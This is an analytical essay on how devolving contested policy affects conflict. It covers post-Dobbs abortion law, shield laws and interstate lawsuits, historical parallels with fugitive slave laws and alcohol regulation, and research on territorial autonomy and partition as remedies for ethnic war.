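The number of abortions nationwide did not fall after the bans. The Society of Family Planning's *#WeCount Report April 2022 through December 2025* (2026) puts the monthly average at 77,560 in 2022 and 93,900 in 2025. The group estimated 22% of the 2025 total because some providers didn't report, and it doesn't know how many people took the pills they received. The count also excludes abortions without a licensed clinician.

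Some patients leave their state for a day or two for an abortion. According to the Guttmacher Institute, a research organization that supports abortion rights, 142,000 people crossed a state line for an abortion in 2025, down from about 170,000 in 2023. Travel fell mainly because more people in states with bans received pills by mail after an online consultation. In the states that had total bans throughout 2024 and 2025, the number who travelled fell from 74,000 in 2024 to 62,000 in 2025, while the number who got pills from clinicians elsewhere rose from about 72,000 to 91,000. The combined total rose from 146,000 to 153,000.

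Travelling to another state for an abortion costs far less than moving there, but it is still easier for people with money and free time. The Guttmacher Institute found that almost 23,000 Texans travelled in 2025, some as far as New York. For a Florida girl under 18 who can't involve a parent, the nearest clinic she can use is in Washington, D.C. Patients can get abortion pills without travelling, and about 42,000 Texans obtained them by telehealth in 2025, up from 12,400 in 2023.

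A state can have the law its legislature wants without getting the result it wanted. Ms. magazine's *Abortion Rates Continue to Climb as Telehealth Reshapes Post-Dobbs America* (2026) reports that abortions inside Mississippi, which brought the case that ended Roe, rose from fewer than 350 in April 2022 to more than 600 in December 2025. These figures omit Mississippians who had abortions elsewhere, so the increase among residents may be smaller. Abortion pills arriving by post make the ban easier to live with for women who reject it, but for its supporters they are a spillover that defeats the purpose of having a separate law.

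### Shield laws and interstate suits

Eight states, including New York, California and Massachusetts, have shield laws that protect clinicians who prescribe abortion pills to patients in states that ban abortion. Under these laws, officials typically may not extradite the clinician or help out-of-state investigators, courts may not enforce judgments from the patient's state, and medical boards may not discipline the clinician for the prescription.

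In January 2025 a Louisiana grand jury indicted Margaret Carpenter, a New York doctor, for prescribing abortion pills to a Louisiana resident. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, refused to extradite her. The US Constitution requires states to hand over people who flee from justice, but that may not apply to a doctor who was never in Louisiana. A Texas court separately ordered Carpenter to pay at least $100,000, and a county clerk in New York refused to file the judgment. Texas then passed a law that lets private citizens sue people who make, mail or distribute the pills. In the first half of 2026, four more states enacted laws against selling or distributing abortion pills.

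The dispute became one between states on 30 September 2026, when Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama filed a *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint* asking the Supreme Court to strike down the shield laws of New York, Massachusetts and California. They cite an estimate that pills from other states account for roughly 1,000 abortions a month in Louisiana, 700 in Alabama and 300 in Arkansas. One of their main claims rests on the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which obliges states to respect each other's laws and court judgments. They also call the pills a public nuisance and accuse the shield states of "one of the most serious interstate aggressions in our Nation's history".

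New York's attorney general, Letitia James, replied that the three states wanted to impose their bans on New York, according to ABC News' *3 GOP states go to US Supreme Court* (2026). Each side therefore says it is defending a state's right to govern itself. Giving each state control over abortion within its borders doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about where an abortion by mail takes place. If it happens where the doctor writes the prescription, Louisiana is interfering in New York, but if it happens where the patient takes the pills, New York is interfering in Louisiana.

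The legal scholar Mary Ziegler told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that no state had previously sued another over the validity of a shield law. She thought the three suing states would have a stronger case if they had first asked a shield state's highest court to make its officials cooperate. The Supreme Court can hear disputes between states directly but rarely does. Henderson (2026) reports in *Abortion Shield Laws Face GOP Push at the Supreme Court* that in early December, 18 Republican attorneys general and 52 Republican members of Congress were urging the Court to take the case.

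Both sides are also fighting over a national rule. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets clinicians prescribe mifepristone, one of the two drugs usually used in a medication abortion, without seeing the patient in person. Louisiana sued to end this. The Supreme Court kept the rule in place in May 2026 while the case continued, and a federal appeals court heard arguments in September. A victory for Louisiana would restrict the drug in New York too. But a federal court ruled in July that the FDA's remaining limits on mifepristone were unlawful, according to AFP's *US court rules abortion pill restrictions 'unlawful'*.

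### Do state laws now fit people better?

Suppose residents who want abortion to be mostly legal reject a ban, and all other residents reject a permissive law. Replacing a permissive law with a ban then reduces the share of a state's residents living under a law they reject only if fewer than half want abortion to be mostly legal. The 13 states with bans hold 23% of the US population. If 40% of their residents want abortion to be mostly legal, replacing Roe's rule with bans cuts the share living under a law they reject from 60% to 40% in those states, which lowers the national share by 4.6 percentage points. If 55% want this, the national share rises by 2.3 points.

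Votes suggest that *s* is below half in some of these states and above it in others. Idaho's voters kept their ban. Kentucky's voters refused in 2022 to add a statement to their constitution that it contains no right to abortion, but the state's ban stayed in place. Texas, Louisiana and Alabama do not let citizens put the question on the ballot themselves. The simple sum also overstates support for the bans, because many people who want abortion to be mostly illegal would allow exceptions that a near-total ban leaves out. In a 2025 survey by the polling organization PRRI, only 13% of Republicans wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases.

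More than three years after Dobbs, Hartig and colleagues asked 8,512 adults about abortion access where they live. Only 38% wanted it to stay about the same, while 32% wanted it to be easier and 27% harder. This gives little sign that most people are happy with how the question has been settled, although some may have been thinking of the distance to a clinic rather than the law.

National opinion on abortion has hardly moved since Dobbs. In January 2026, 60% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, compared with 61% just before the ruling and 63% in 2024. But the gap between the parties has doubled since 2007, from 24 points to 48, with support now at 84% among Democrats and 36% among Republicans. *Largest gap between Democrats and Republicans on abortion legality* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that this is the widest gap since the Pew Research Center began asking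 the question. Much of the widening came before 2022, so Dobbs can't explain all of it. The latest change came from Republicans, whose support fell by five points in two years.

Abortion seems to matter less to voters than it did. The Salt Lake Tribune cites a Pew poll in which 46% of voters called it very important to their vote in 2026, down from 56% in 2022. The fall may be steeper among Democrats. The Guardian reported that the share of Democrats calling it important to their vote dropped from 55% in 2024 to 36% a year later, while Republicans' interest held about steady.

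Devolution may have helped calm voters over abortion by giving people in permissive states less to fear. Mailed abortion pills may have helped too, by making the bans less painful for women who would otherwise have had to travel. If so, the same shipments that calmed voters gave state governments a reason to sue each other. But concern about the economy may instead have displaced concern about abortion. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of voters called the economy very important.

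### Fugitive slave laws

States have refused to help enforce each other's moral laws before. By the early nineteenth century, northern states had ended slavery or were phasing it out, while southern states kept it. The Constitution let each state choose, but it required free states to return enslaved people who escaped to them.

Congress passed a law in 1793 to enforce this duty, and several northern states responded with "personal liberty laws" that gave accused fugitives some legal protection. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the Supreme Court struck down one of these laws but indicated that states did not have to use their own officers to help capture fugitives. Massachusetts and other states then forbade their officials to take part. Like today's shield laws, these measures let a state withhold its help without openly claiming power over another state's territory.

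Slaveholders demanded stronger federal enforcement, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 provided it. Federal commissioners decided cases without a jury, and the accused could not testify. A commissioner earned ten dollars for sending someone into slavery and five for letting the person go. Officers could order bystanders to help capture fugitives. In 1854, people in Boston who had regarded slavery as a southern crime watched soldiers march a captive, Anthony Burns, to the harbour, and some were ready to use force to free him.

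Few people needed to cross the border for this to happen. The 1850 census recorded about 1,000 escapes in a year, out of 3.2 million enslaved people. But each case forced a free state either to take part in slavery or to defy the slave states. In its December 1860 declaration of the causes of its secession, South Carolina listed northern states that had obstructed the return of fugitives. The conflict had deeper causes, above all slavery and its spread into new territories, so milder fugitive laws might only have delayed the war.

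In 1854, Congress let settlers in Kansas decide whether to allow slavery there. Supporters and opponents of slavery hurried in to win the vote, making migration itself part of the conflict. The two sides set up rival governments and killed dozens of people in the fighting.

### Alcohol after Prohibition

Alcohol also divided the country, but that conflict ended more quietly. The Twenty-first Amendment repealed national Prohibition in December 1933 and returned control of alcohol law to the states. Many of them let counties and towns decide, which is called local option. Oklahoma kept its ban on liquor until 1959 and Mississippi until 1966, and some counties still forbid sales.

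Drinkers and liquor regularly crossed these borders. Shops opened just beyond the county line, and Mississippi taxed liquor that its own law banned. Yet these spillovers mostly led to police work, local elections and lawsuits about trade. One reason is that the Twenty-first Amendment forbids bringing alcohol into a state in violation of that state's laws. A wet state therefore could not count on constitutional support for a shield law protecting people who shipped whiskey into Mississippi.

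However, local option had not settled the conflict over alcohol before Prohibition. In 1890 the Supreme Court ruled that Iowa, which was dry, could not stop the sale of imported liquor in its original packaging. Campaigners won one dry county after another, but many supporters of the Anti-Saloon League, their most powerful organization, saw these as steps towards a dry nation. In 1913 the League began campaigning for a national ban. Congress restricted shipments into dry states that same year, but the League carried on and won its constitutional amendment six years later.

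After 1933 few people still thought a national ban could work. The calm that followed may therefore be due as much to the failure of Prohibition as to local option, which now operated in more peaceful conditions than before Prohibition. Even then, the drinking age became a federal issue again. States had set different ages, and teenagers were dying on the roads as they drove home from states where they could drink. In 1984 Congress pressed every state to adopt an age of 21 by threatening to withhold highway money.

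### What separates the cases

| | Slavery before 1861 | Abortion since 2022 | Alcohol since 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the border | People escaping, and their pursuers | Patients, pills and legal demands | Drinkers and bottles |
| Whom people see as wronged | For opponents, the enslaved; for slaveholders, themselves as owners | For one side, the unborn child; for the other, the pregnant woman | Mostly the drinker and the family, and victims of drunk drivers |
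| National power | Congress forced free states to return fugitives | Congress, the courts and the FDA could still change the rule everywhere | The Constitution supports a dry state's border |

Traffic across the border can't be the whole explanation, since there was plenty of it in the quiet case. It seems to provoke intense conflict when people believe that it helps someone commit a serious wrong or helps a victim escape one. Someone who dislikes her neighbour's drinking can let him drive to the next county to drink, but no state line satisfies the external preference of someone who believes that abortion kills a child, or of someone who believes that a ban endangers women.

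The prospect of a single national rule raises the stakes further. A county that votes to ban alcohol sales today has little reason to fear that its neighbours will soon set the rules for every county. But both sides in the abortion dispute can hope to win at the Supreme Court, in Congress or at the FDA, and each has reason to worry that the other will win first. The history of alcohol is the best evidence for this, because the prospect of a national rule changed while the substance and much of the local regulatory system stayed the same. Still, three cases can't separate these influences from everything else that differed between 1850, 1933 and 2022.

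### Would one national rule have been worse?

Defenders of federalism can answer that all this trouble is mild compared with a fight over one rule for everyone. Roe was such a rule. For nearly fifty years it made Supreme Court appointments a contest over abortion, and anti-abortion extremists killed at least eleven people. A national ban would have put around 60% of Americans under a law they reject. Control of Congress is so closely contested that either side's national law might last only until the other side won enough seats to repeal it.

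Defenders of leaving these laws to the states can also argue that states are now quarrelling because they interfere with each other. In their view, shield laws and attempts to prosecute doctors in New York both violate the principle that each state governs only itself, and clearer rules about which state's law applies would restore it. The Twenty-first Amendment gives this argument some support, since it established in advance that wet states could not send alcohol into dry ones in violation of their laws. But a similar rule for abortion pills would settle the dispute in favor of the states that ban abortion. Relations between governments would be calmer, but people who now receive pills by mail would lose that access.

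The reply is stronger against a national ban than against a national right to abortion. A permissive national rule would leave about 38% of Americans under a law they reject, and devolution improves on that only if opponents of abortion outnumber supporters in the states that ban it. A national compromise might do better than either. A third of the people Hartig and colleagues surveyed said that two statements both described their views at least somewhat well: that the decision should be the woman's alone, and that an embryo is a person with rights.

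Germany's parties reached such a compromise after reunification, when East and West at first kept different abortion laws. Since 1995, abortion in the first twelve weeks has been formally unlawful but unpunished if the woman has had counselling. In the United States, the parties have moved so far apart that a similar law would have trouble getting through Congress.

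## Regional self-rule and violence across countries

American states mostly fight over abortion in court, but elsewhere disputes over who should govern a region have led to civil wars. Governments often try to prevent or end these wars by granting territorial autonomy, which is self-rule for a region within a larger state. Quebec, Aceh in Indonesia and the states of Nigeria all have some degree of it. Comparisons of hundreds of ethnic groups suggest that autonomy makes rebellion against the state less likely, but that it can let a region's dominant group exclude other groups living there.

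### Appeasing minorities or equipping them

Supporters of autonomy argue that a minority with its own regional government can run its schools and use its language, which gives it less reason to rebel. Cederman, Hug and colleagues (2015), in *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict*, trace much of this argument to Tiebout's model. Autonomy may also protect a minority because a national government finds it harder to break promises to a group that has its own institutions.

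Sceptics point to the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which gave ethnic groups their own republics and broke up, partly violently, in the early 1990s. The political scientist Jack Snyder wrote that regional autonomy has a "terrible track record". A regional parliament with a budget and a police force can become ready to govern an independent state, and regional parties competing for the same voters may make increasingly extreme demands. India made Nagaland a full state in 1963, but armed groups there kept fighting and asked for more.

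Cederman and colleagues object that the sceptics mostly study places where people fought, so they overlook wars that autonomy may have prevented. Some of the best-known wars also followed the removal of autonomy. The Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević revoked Kosovo's autonomy in 1990, and open conflict broke out a few years later.

### Before a war and after one

Cederman and colleagues followed politically active ethnic groups around the world from 1946 to 2009, including those that stayed peaceful, and counted the rebellions each group started over territory. Groups with neither autonomy nor a share of power in the central government started 100 rebellions in 10,490 group-years (one group observed for one year), or about one every 105 group-years. Groups with autonomy alone started one every 221 group-years, and groups with a share of central power started one every 610.

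These raw figures mix groups that had already fought the government with groups that never had. The table separates them and adjusts for differences such as group size and national income. It compares their odds of a new rebellion with those of similar groups that had neither autonomy nor central power.

| What the group has | No earlier war with the government | After an earlier war |
|---|---|---|
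| Autonomy only | 76% lower | 28% lower (could be chance) |
| A share of central power | 86% lower | 79% lower |

Cederman and colleagues conclude that autonomy alone may be "too little, too late" once a group has fought the state. War leaves behind distrust, weapons and factions that reject any compromise. In 1996 one Muslim rebel movement in the southern Philippines accepted autonomy, but a more radical one rejected the deal and fought on. A place in the national government gives former rebels a stake in the country and some control over how the state treats them. After Nigeria defeated the breakaway state of Biafra in 1970, the government granted an amnesty and took members of the Igbo, the group that had tried to secede, back into the civil service. More than forty years later, the war had not resumed.

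They advise combining autonomy with a share of central power after a war. Groups that had both were clearly less likely to rebel again than groups that had neither, but the difference between having both and having autonomy alone could be due to chance. The result for autonomy alone is also uncertain, so it doesn't show that autonomy alone fails after a war.

Revoking autonomy seems to make rebellion more likely. The odds of rebellion were about six times as high for groups that had lost autonomy within the previous two years as for otherwise similar groups. If a study counts these groups among those without autonomy, part of the apparent benefit of autonomy is really the harm done by revoking it. Siroky and Cuffe, in *Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism*, therefore separate groups that have autonomy now from those that lost it and those that never had it.

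Results also depend on how researchers measure self-rule. In *Territorial arrangements and ethnic conflict management*, Neudorfer, Theuerkauf and Wolff (2025) ran the same statistical test on measures from ten datasets. Countries whose regions had their own elected institutions or could borrow money had fewer ethnic civil wars. Regional control of education made no clear difference. Neither did the share of the population with regional autonomy, a measure from the same family of data that Cederman and colleagues used. But comparing whole countries can miss differences between groups in the same country.

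Negotiators can run into the same confusion. The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which were meant to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine, called for decentralization, but according to Neudorfer and colleagues, the Russian, Ukrainian and regional representatives all understood the word differently.

### Governments choose who gets autonomy

Governments choose which regions get autonomy, and their choices can make it look better or worse at preventing violence than it is. Suppose autonomy halves the risk of rebellion, and a government grants it only to restless regions, where the risk falls from 4% a year to 2%. If the calm regions have a risk of 1%, the autonomous regions will still be twice as likely to rebel as the others, even though autonomy helped. But a government may instead refuse autonomy to the regions it fears most and grant it to the calm ones, which would make autonomy appear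 to reduce violence even if it had no effect.

Cederman and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using colonial history. France governed its colonies centrally, while Britain often ruled through local chiefs and left them considerable powers, a practice many former British colonies kept after independence. Small groups seldom get autonomy anywhere, but large groups are more likely to get it in a former British colony than in a former French one, for reasons that have little to do with how rebellious they are today. The researchers used this difference as an instrument, a factor that affects who gets autonomy but has no other influence on war.

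In these former colonies, an ordinary comparison showed almost no link between autonomy and rebellion. Estimates using the instrument showed that autonomy reduced rebellion substantially. The difference suggests that governments tend to grant autonomy where they expect trouble. If so, ordinary comparisons understate its benefits.

The evidence for this is fairly weak, however. The link between the instrument and autonomy was significant only at the 10% level, and a weak instrument can give misleading estimates. British rule may also have affected large groups in ways unrelated to autonomy. *The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Warfare* describes a common claim, which it says rests on scant evidence, that Britain did more than France to organize its colonies along communal lines and so caused more ethnic violence. If that claim is right, even for large groups only, the instrument affects war other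 than through autonomy.

Governments granted ethnic groups autonomy 262 times between 1950 and 2010, and groups were more likely to be fighting a civil war when this happened. They were at war in almost 10% of these cases, compared with 3% in other years, and on average those wars had already lasted nearly seven years. Over the same six decades, Tranchant finds in *Decentralisation, Regional Autonomy and Ethnic Civil Wars* that groups with a formal autonomous status were less likely to be at war.

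Among groups that eventually won formal autonomous status, the chance of being at war was 1.9% ten years before the grant, peaked at 3.4% four years before it, and fell to almost zero ten years after it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that autonomy fuels rebellion. But when researchers count actual transfers of power instead of formal status, the risk falls from 3.8% ten years before the transfer to 2% at the time and zero ten years later. It fell about as fast before the transfer as after it, so some of these conflicts may have been fading anyway.

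For groups without a local majority in any region, the risk of war was close to zero ten years before they gained formal autonomy, 1.7% when they gained it, and zero again eight years later. Some of these groups may have fought because they had no other way to gain autonomy. Other groups may also learn from their success. In the ten years after one group gained formal autonomy, the risk of war among other groups in the same country rose from 1.5% to 3%.

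Autonomy can also change how a war ends. Since 1945 it has tended to hold states together in peacetime, but during large civil wars it has made a group's region more likely to emerge as an independent state. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be partly right. A regional government gives its people less reason to fight, but if war comes anyway, they already have much of what a new state needs. (Whether full separation then keeps the peace is a separate question.)

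### Conflict inside the region

Ethnic civil war became less common after the mid-1990s. *Predicting the decline of ethnic civil war* attributes this partly to regional autonomy, along with group rights, power sharing, democratization and peacekeeping. Meanwhile, violence between ethnic groups within regions has increased. Juon (2024), in *Territorial Autonomy and the Trade-Off between Civil and Communal Violence*, asked whether autonomy shifts violence from the national to the regional level.

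Juon studied all 139 countries in which ethnic minorities make up at least 5% of the population, from 1989 to 2019. He scored every region's autonomy from 0 to 1, based on its legal powers over policy, money and its own political offices. In each region he identified a majority, usually the largest group, and treated all other groups as minorities. He recorded civil violence, which is fighting between an ethnic group and the central government, and communal violence, which is fighting between two ethnic groups. He included only conflicts that killed at least 25 people in a single year.

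The next table compares regions that have no autonomy with regions that have the maximum. The approximate yearly risks follow from Juon's estimates.

| Type of violence | Effect of full autonomy | Approximate yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Regional majority against the central government | down 69% | from 1.5% to 0.5% |
| Regional minority against the central government | down 69% | from 0.3% to 0.1% |
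| Regional majority against a minority, all pairs | no significant change | about 0.1% |
| Regional majority against a minority, when only one of them has a share of central power | up almost eightfold | from 0.05% to 0.4% |

These risks are small in any one year but add up. If they stayed constant for thirty years, a regional majority's chance of fighting the central government would be about 36% without autonomy and 13% with it. For a majority and a minority with unequal standing in the capital, the chance of fighting each other would be about 1% without autonomy and 11% with it.

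The eightfold increase compares the two extremes of autonomy after statistical adjustments. The raw counts in Juon's online appendix show a smaller difference. Pairs with unequal standing, meaning that only one group had a share of central power, fought in 0.06% of years in regions without autonomy and 0.11% of years in regions with some. Pairs with equal standing fought more often overall, but less often in regions with autonomy (0.17%) than in regions without it (0.23%). The figures for unequal pairs rest on only 112 recorded cases, and one conflict can account for several cases if it spreads across regions.

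Juon's averages allow a rough comparison of the two effects in a region with one dominant group and three smaller ones, each with a different standing in national government from the dominant group. Full autonomy would lower the yearly risk of rebellion by 1.01 percentage points for the dominant group and 0.22 points for each smaller group, or 1.67 points in total. It would raise the risk of communal violence by 0.33 points between the dominant group and each smaller one, or 0.99 points in total. Violence would break out less often, but a larger share of the outbreaks would be communal. The comparison leaves out deaths, and a civil war can kill far more people than a communal clash.

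Juon also tested his two main findings with a version of the colonial instrument. The estimated increase in communal violence between groups with unequal standing was larger and remained statistically significant. The estimated reduction in civil violence was also larger, but it could be due to chance.

### New majorities and new minorities

Regional governments give out jobs and land, decide where roads go, and may receive income from oil. Juon argues that the more autonomy a region has, the more these decisions matter, and that the group that wins regional power has good reason to keep the benefits for itself. In this account, people outside that group become an internal minority and come to blame the region's rulers more than the national government.

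In Aceh, autonomy ended a war of secession that lasted from 1976 to 2005. Former Acehnese militants then took complete control of the province and discriminated against minorities in the highlands. Many highlanders left, and others campaigned for their own province. In 2009 Acehnese militants killed people demonstrating for a separate province, and in 2013 another crackdown led to clashes with dozens of casualties. The militants had little to fear from the national government because the Acehnese had a share of power in it and the highlanders did not.

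Conflict can also arise when the regional minority has allies in the national government. In Nigeria's Plateau state, groups that the authorities recognized as indigenous controlled the state government, while the Hausa-Fulani minority was well represented in the federal government. Such a minority may make large demands and even use violence to get the national government to intervene. The regional majority may refuse to compromise because the regional government is its only protection. Federal authorities intervened repeatedly in Plateau, at one point suspending its autonomy, but this only convinced indigenous leaders that northern Muslims were plotting to take their land.

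A national government that includes both groups in a local conflict can put pressure on both. In Nigeria's Ondo state, the Ilaje-dominated government drew a map in 1998 that put an oil-rich area in Ilaje territory, and fighting broke out between the Ilaje and the Ijaw minority. The Ilaje were represented in the federal government through the larger Yoruba group, to which they belong, but the Ijaw were not represented. After Ijaw representatives joined the federal government in 2007, researchers recorded no new communal violence in Ondo. Juon selected Ondo because it fitted his statistical model, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it independently.

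He did test other implications. In satellite images, greater autonomy goes with brighter night lights where regional majorities live and dimmer ones where minorities live, which suggests that the majorities gain economically. In surveys, members of regional majorities were less likely to say their group suffered discrimination if their region had more autonomy, but minorities showed no clear change. The surveys had no question about whom people blamed, so they can't show that minorities' anger shifted from the capital to the regional majority.

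The count of communal violence also leaves out attacks on unarmed civilians by regional authorities or armed groups. Juon examined such attacks in Africa and Asia and found that autonomy substantially increased the risk that regional majorities would attack minorities. The increase was largest where the majority had a share of central power and the minority had none.

Juon recommends giving both groups a share of power in the capital and, where possible, in the region as well. He cites research from Nigeria that found less violence between groups where they shared power in local government. If autonomy is safest when rival groups govern together, it can't fully replace cooperation between them.

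### How much of this is conflict over values?

These studies classify people by ethnicity, not belief, and two groups can share most of their moral views and still fight over land. The Ilaje and the Ijaw fought over oil. Most of Aceh's highlanders are Muslims like the Acehnese, so their quarrel with the Acehnese was mainly about power and jobs, not religion.

Other ethnic conflicts do concern rules. In 1972 the government of Sindh, a province of Pakistan, tried to make Sindhi its only official language. This would have excluded the Mohajirs, mostly Urdu-speaking families who had come from India, from the provincial administration. The policy clearly increased rule mismatch among the Mohajirs, though it also threatened their jobs.

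Autonomy may calm disputes over language better than disputes over morals, because people often care less about which language others use than about whether others act morally. A Sindhi speaker can want local schools to teach in Sindhi without caring which language schools in Punjab use.

Minorities within a region may be in less danger when the dispute is moral rather than ethnic. A resident of Easton who objects to Sunday trading can change her mind or persuade some neighbours, and she probably agrees with the majority about other things. A highlander in Aceh can't become Acehnese by changing his opinion, and his ethnicity may affect his chances of getting land, a government job and police protection.

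## Partition and secession

Partition divides a state's territory between separate authorities, whether or not other countries recognize them, whereas autonomy keeps both sides of a conflict inside one state. Secession is a partition in which a region leaves the state. Some political scientists argue that nothing short of partition will keep the peace after the worst ethnic wars. Only about twenty civil wars since 1945 have ended in partition, and researchers working from nearly the same list have reached opposite conclusions about whether it keeps the peace.

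### Fear between neighbours

The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann (1996), in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars*, argued that an ethnic war ends for good only when the two groups live in separate, defensible regions. He wrote that war hardens ethnic identities because attackers pick their victims by ethnicity, so even people who never cared much about their group come to need its protection. Stories of atrocities also make them less willing to trust anyone outside it.

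When the fighting stops, each group still wants armed men nearby. Its neighbours can't tell whether those men are guarding their own village or preparing to attack the next one, so they arm themselves too. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. It is worst where the groups live among each other, because a small, isolated settlement is easy to attack and hard to rescue, and whoever strikes first has the advantage. A promise to share power doesn't remove the fear, since the weaker side can't enforce it. Kaufmann thought only physical separation would end the fear. He first held that the separate regions need not be sovereign, but later argued that they should be. In *When All Else Fails* (1998), he recommended separation for only the most extreme cases.

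Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2009), in *What's in a Line?*, doubt that ethnic wars differ from other civil wars in this way. In most civil wars, fighters identify victims through local knowledge of who supports whom, not by their looks. During the Greek civil war, villagers knew each other's politics so well that changing sides was hardly possible. If the same fear can follow any civil war, and many countries have recovered from one without dividing, separation can't be the only way to resolve it.

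Living apart may make a first war more likely. *Segregation and the Onset of Civil War* finds that ethnic segregation helps predict where civil wars break out, and argues that a group concentrated in its own territory has more motive to rebel and is better able to do so. This finding is only about how wars start, so separation might still help once a war has made people afraid of each other.

### Three readings of one list

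Sambanis (2000), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, ran the first broad statistical test. He listed 125 civil wars since 1944, of which 21 led to partition. Two years later, war had returned after 5 of the 21 partitions (24%) and had returned or never stopped in 27 of the 104 other cases (26%). Eight of those 27 wars had never stopped, and excluding them lowers the rate for undivided countries to 20%. Partition still showed no clear benefit after he adjusted for the number of victims, how each war ended and other differences. He found weak evidence that it reduced violence short of war, but this result was sensitive to small changes in the statistical model.

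Sambanis grouped recognized new states, such as Bangladesh, with breakaway regions that hardly any country recognizes, such as Northern Cyprus. Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, separated the two. They also left out wars they considered irrelevant to partition, such as ideological ones. That left 72 wars, which they sorted by what followed.

| Arrangement after the war | Violence resumed within two years |
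|---|---|
| Partition into recognized states | 14% |
| Separation without recognition | 50% |
| One unitary state | 63% |
| Autonomy inside the old state | 67% |

Chapman and Roeder attribute the difference to what each arrangement leaves the two sides to fight over. Two recognized states have few decisions to make together, and either can escalate a quarrel only by attacking across an international border. Chapman and Roeder also expected the old state to lose interest in the land it had given up, citing Russia, where support for claims on Crimea and other lost areas declined rapidly after 1991. Russia annexed Crimea seven years after they published this, and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

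Johnson (2008), in *Partitioning to Peace*, objected that Sambanis had tested partition itself rather than the separation of peoples that Kaufmann wanted. A new border can leave peoples as mixed as before. Johnson built an index of how far each partition had separated the warring groups and applied it to every civil war that ended in partition between 1945 and 2004. Where the separation was complete, neither war nor low-level violence returned for at least five years. He also reports that these partitions did better than other endings to ethnic wars. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reply that he compared partitions only with each other, so he couldn't show that a divided country does better than an undivided one.

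### Taking the favourable result apart

Chapman and Roeder's result was the strongest statistical evidence for partition, so Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reproduced the analysis exactly, then changed one analytical choice at a time.

The data contain only seven recognized partitions: India–Pakistan, Israel–Palestine, Bangladesh, Namibia, Eritrea, Bosnia, and Croatia. Violence resumed within two years in one of the seven, Israel–Palestine, which gives the 14% figure. Bosnia is counted because it left Yugoslavia, although the Bosniaks, Croats, and Serbs who fought each other there still share a state.

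Chapman and Roeder had counted any return to serious violence, including violence short of war. When Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl counted only renewed war, the estimated benefit of partition fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. They consider this damaging because partition is supposed to stop disputes from escalating into war. But only 16 of the 72 conflicts returned to war. At that rate, one or two new wars would be expected after seven partitions even if partition had no effect, with about a one-in-six chance of none. With so few partitions, the analysis could easily miss a real benefit.

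Chapman and Roeder's theory is about groups that want their own state, but Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl judged that only 39 of the 72 wars in the sample were fought by such groups. The others included Algeria's war against Islamist rebels and a communist rebellion in Burma. Among the 39, the estimated benefit of partition was about a third smaller, with a p-value of 0.12. If partition had no effect, a result at least this strong would turn up about 12% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The result lost significance partly because there were fewer wars to compare.

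The coding of Croatia alone has a large effect on the estimated benefit of partition. Croatia broke away from Yugoslavia in 1991, and Serbs in its Krajina region then tried to break away from Croatia. Chapman and Roeder count a recognized partition only from 1995, when the second war ended, so they credit partition with the peace that followed. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl count a partition in 1991 that failed to stop the violence, and none in 1995, when Croatia had defeated the Krajina Serbs. With this correction, the estimated benefit falls by 44% and is barely significant.

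The result depends heavily on how one case, Croatia, is counted. Violence resumed after about six in ten of the wars that ended without recognized partition. If partition made no difference, a rough calculation gives about a 2% chance that violence would resume after no more than one of the seven partitions. If Croatia counts as a second failure, the chance of two or fewer is about 10%.

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also assembled new data on 145 civil wars, with 12 clear partitions and 10 doubtful ones. They counted new wars between different groups as well as a return of the old one, which is a harder test for partition but fair to the people who live there. Partition had no reliable effect on renewed war, and the direction of the estimate changed with the list of partitions they used. Higher incomes and faster growth after the war were better predictors of peace. They don't claim to prove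 that partition never works.

### What happened after five separations

The number of years a study covers matters as much as the list of cases. Sambanis looked two years ahead in his main tests, as did Chapman and Roeder in theirs. By that standard, the separations of India from Pakistan and Eritrea from Ethiopia were successes.

| Separation | How it came about | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 1947 | Party leaders accepted a British plan amid massacres | Several wars and a long insurgency in Kashmir |
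| Cyprus, 1974 | Turkey invaded after a coup by Greek officers | No further war, but no settlement |
| Czech Republic and Slovakia, 1993 | The two governments negotiated | Peace and close cooperation |
| Eritrea and Ethiopia, 1993 | Rebels won a war, then held a referendum that Ethiopia accepted | A border war from 1998 to 2000 |
| Sudan and South Sudan, 2011 | A peace agreement led to a referendum | Border fighting, then civil war inside South Sudan |

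The partition of India and Pakistan left large minorities on each side and did not settle who would get Kashmir, which both countries claimed. Creating Pakistan separated many Muslims from Hindus, but the country's eastern and western halves differed in language and had very unequal power, and in 1971 the east broke away as Bangladesh. Refugees from the east also displaced tribal peoples in north-eastern India, and Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl link this displacement to later insurgencies there.

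Eritrea is a difficult case for the view that separation is enough to prevent war. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl say that Eritreans and Ethiopians had separated completely before the war of 1998, which killed tens of thousands of people. That overstates the separation, since Ethiopia expelled about 75,000 people of Eritrean origin once the fighting began. But the war was fought by two armies over a badly defined border, not by frightened neighbours in mixed villages.

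Johnson treats Cyprus as a success. After fighting in 1963, many Turkish Cypriots moved into defended enclaves, but this partial separation did not last. The Turkish invasion of 1974 separated the two populations almost completely, and there has been no war since. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl credit Turkish deterrence instead. Violence between the communities had almost stopped by 1968, while they still lived partly mixed, because Turkey threatened to intervene. The war of 1974 began with a coup instigated from outside, and the Turkish army has deterred another war since. Greek and Turkish Cypriots have made millions of visits across the line since crossings opened in 2003, with little violence, so evidently many of them can meet without fighting.

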